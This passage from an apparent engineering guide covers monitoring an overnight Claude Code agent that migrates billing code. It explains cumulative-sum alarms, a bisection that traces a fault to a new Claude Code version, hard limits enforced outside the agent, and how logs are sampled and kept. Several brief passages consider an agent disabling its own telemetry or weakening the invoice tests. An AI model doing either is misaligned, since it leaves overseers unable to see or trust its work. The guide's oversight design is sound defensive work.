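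The two-signal rule would be dangerous for wrong invoices, which may affect no other signal. But some signals are nearly exact. A past invoice's total either matches or doesn't, and 50 missing checks can't be due to chance. The company therefore lets the heartbeat, the invoice comparison and the number of checks each stop the run alone, and applies the two-signal rule to the other nine signals.

### Baselines and the cumulative-sum chart

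Normal readings differ between types of work. On good nights, the agent uses about 500 output tokens for each of the 400 files that need only renaming and 2,000 for each of the other 200, an average of 1,000 per file. A single limit of 1,500 would set off the alarm whenever the agent worked on the harder files, and would miss a doubling from 500 to 1,000 on the easy ones.

The company calculates how many tokens each hour's work should have used. If the agent finishes 40 easy files at 500 tokens each and 20 hard ones at 2,000 each, the expected use is 40 × 500 + 20 × 2,000 = 60,000 tokens. If it actually uses 69,000, the hour scores 115, where 100 is normal. The baseline should come from a fixed set of good nights, because a rolling average would shift with a slow decline and hide it.

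On good nights these scores have a standard deviation of 10. A simple alarm might go off at 130, three standard deviations above normal, but a moderate rise could last all night without reaching that limit. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses instead:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + score − 105)

The first 5 points above normal don't count, so ordinary variation tends to pull the sum back to zero. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds 50. On Tuesday night the readings are as follows:

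| Hour ending | 11 p.m. | Midnight | 1 a.m. | 2 a.m. | 3 a.m. | 4 a.m. | 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 95 | 105 | 100 | 115 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 55 |

No score reaches 130, but the sum passes 50 at 5 a.m., with three hours and about 600 steps left. The sum was last at zero at 1 a.m., which suggests the trouble began around then.

If the scores are independent and normally distributed, each alarm goes off falsely on about 1% of ten-hour nights. When the true level rises by 15 points and stays there, the simple limit takes 15 hours on average to go off, and the chart takes about six. The simple limit catches a sudden jump to 200 just as fast and is easier to explain, so the company might keep both. Detecting a fall, such as when a model stops reasoning, requires a second sum that counts in the other direction.

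### From the alarm to the cause

The signal for identical tool calls also goes off at 4:20 a.m., because the agent keeps reopening the same files. The chart's alarm at 5 a.m. is therefore the second alarm, and the monitor stops the run. The company's procedure has four steps.

1. **Stop at a checkpoint.** The harness commits its work after every accepted file. The monitor lets the agent finish the current file, then prevents further model calls. It would stop the agent at once, in the middle of a file, only if the agent were doing damage outside its container.
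2. **Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone restarts the session, a program copies the trace, saved requests, run record, code and test database to storage that the agent can't write to. Claude Code numbers its events from zero in each process, and a resumed session can repeat those numbers, so the engineer should sort the events by time.
3. **Rerun the work on the known-good version.** The engineer restores the 1 a.m. checkpoint, including the conversation, and has the known-good version convert the next 30 files. The tools run for real instead of returning recorded results.
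4. **Change one layer at a time.** Starting from the known-good version, she adds the differences from Tuesday's configuration one after another until the fault returns.

The run records show three differences between Tuesday and the last good night: the lock file, the engineer's instructions and the version of Claude Code. Somebody had approved each as minor. The engineer reruns every combination four times and counts the runs with high token use:

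| Configuration | Lock file | Instructions | Claude Code | Runs with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-good version | Old | Old | Old | 0 of 4 |
| Lock file added | New | Old | Old | 0 of 4 |
| Instructions added | New | New | Old | 1 of 4 |
| Claude Code added | New | New | New | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Code alone | Old | Old | New | 3 of 4 |

She had decided beforehand to count two faulty runs out of four as the fault returning. A healthy configuration that shows high token use in 5% of runs will have at least two bad runs out of four only 1.4% of the time, compared with 82% for a faulty one that shows it in 60% of runs. By this rule, the one bad run after the change of instructions is probably due to chance.

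Keeping each change in place while adding the next can reveal a fault that needs two changes together, which testing them separately could miss. The last combination is the full configuration from Tuesday, so the fault should return at some point. The final row then tests whether the new Claude Code causes the fault by itself, and it does.

Claude Code compacts a conversation by replacing the earlier part with a summary to save space, and it logs the approximate size before and after. On Tuesday the first compaction, at 12:58 a.m., left 9,000 tokens, compared with about 30,000 on good nights. This suggests that the new version writes shorter summaries, so the agent had to read the same files again. A 20-step test would not have reached a compaction, since the first one came after some 600 steps.

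The company goes back to the old version of Claude Code for Wednesday night. The extra reading was expensive but not necessarily harmful. The engineer still has to check the 200 or so files the agent finished after 1 a.m., because a summary that left out which files the agent had read might also have left out a rule about dates.

If the known-good version had also failed in the reruns, the likely causes would have been harder files, something outside the run record, or the provider's serving software. Sending the same work to the same snapshot on another cloud platform would help test for a serving fault, since most of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 were rare or absent on other platforms. If neither version had failed, the best explanation would have been a temporary fault or chance. The company could then resume from the checkpoint, but it should keep the trace in case the failure recurs.

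### Limits the agent can't change

Alarms indicate that something may have gone wrong. Hard limits restrict the damage if the alarms fail, so the limits have to work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

| Limit | Setting for the migration | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $200, about twice a normal night | A gateway that holds the API key |
| Model calls | 4,000 | The same gateway |
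| End time | 8:30 a.m. | A scheduler outside the container |
| No accepted file | 45 minutes | The monitor |
| Files | A copy of the code, with read-only tests | File permissions |
| Network | The gateway and the package registry | A firewall |

The gateway is a small program that all model calls pass through. The agent never has the API key, so it can't bypass the gateway to spend more. The gateway should also track spending, because Anthropic describes Claude Code's cost metrics as approximations.

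A limit on spending alone would let a stuck agent waste half the night's budget before the limit took effect. The 45-minute rule stops it sooner. On an average night the agent completes a file every minute, so 45 minutes without one is unusual, although the file containing the function that rounds money might take that long. The company can list that file as an exception and allow it more time, as long as the agent can't edit the list.

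The monitoring needs the same protection. An administrator can use Claude Code's managed settings to lock the address telemetry is sent to. Someone could still switch an exporter off, so the administrator has to lock the exporter settings too. Otherwise an agent with permission to edit its user's settings could, by accident or on purpose, leave the next session without a log. The monitor should raise an alarm when data is missing, especially if new commits keep arriving after the trace stops.

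### What people still read

On Wednesday morning the engineer spends an hour on the trace even if no alarm has gone off. She spends half of that hour reading 60 steps chosen at random from the 2,000, at 30 seconds a step. If 20 of the 2,000 steps contain a mistake, she has about a 46% chance of seeing at least one. If three edits together have weakened the invoice tests, she has a 9% chance of seeing any of them. Random reading therefore helps her estimate how common ordinary mistakes are, but it will probably miss rare ones. If all 60 steps are clean, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of steps are bad.

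She spends the other half hour on steps likely to matter: every change to a test, every edit to code that handles money, every denied action, and the first few steps after each compaction. She reads these in stretches of about ten steps to see how the edits fit together. A program picks the random steps after the run is over, so the agent can't learn from its instructions or files which ones she will read.

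The company also learns what its alarms miss by having someone read the logs from nights when none went off. If the reviewer finds a serious mistake in those logs, the company turns it into a new test for the monitor.

### How long to keep the logs

Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. That is too soon for billing software. Accountants might not find a rounding error until they close the quarter, more than 90 days after the run, and they may need several more weeks to trace it.

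| Record | Approximate size per night | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Run record and hourly scores | A few kilobytes | As long as the converted code is in use |
| Spans without message content | 4 MB | Two years |
| Full requests and responses | 1.2 GB before compression | 180 days; longer for nights with an alarm |

The full requests are large because each one repeats the conversation so far. At an average of 150,000 tokens and about four bytes per token, 2,000 requests come to 1.2 GB. Storing that costs very little, and the repeated text compresses well.

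Privacy is a better reason to delete the logged requests, because they contain whatever the agent read, which could include customers' names, addresses and payment details. The company can avoid much of this problem by filling the test database with invented customers before the migration starts. To keep transcripts longer, it should raise Claude Code's `cleanupPeriodDays` setting on the machine that runs the agent. Claude Code logs the number of transcripts deleted after each clean-up, so the company can check that the setting works before it needs an old trace.
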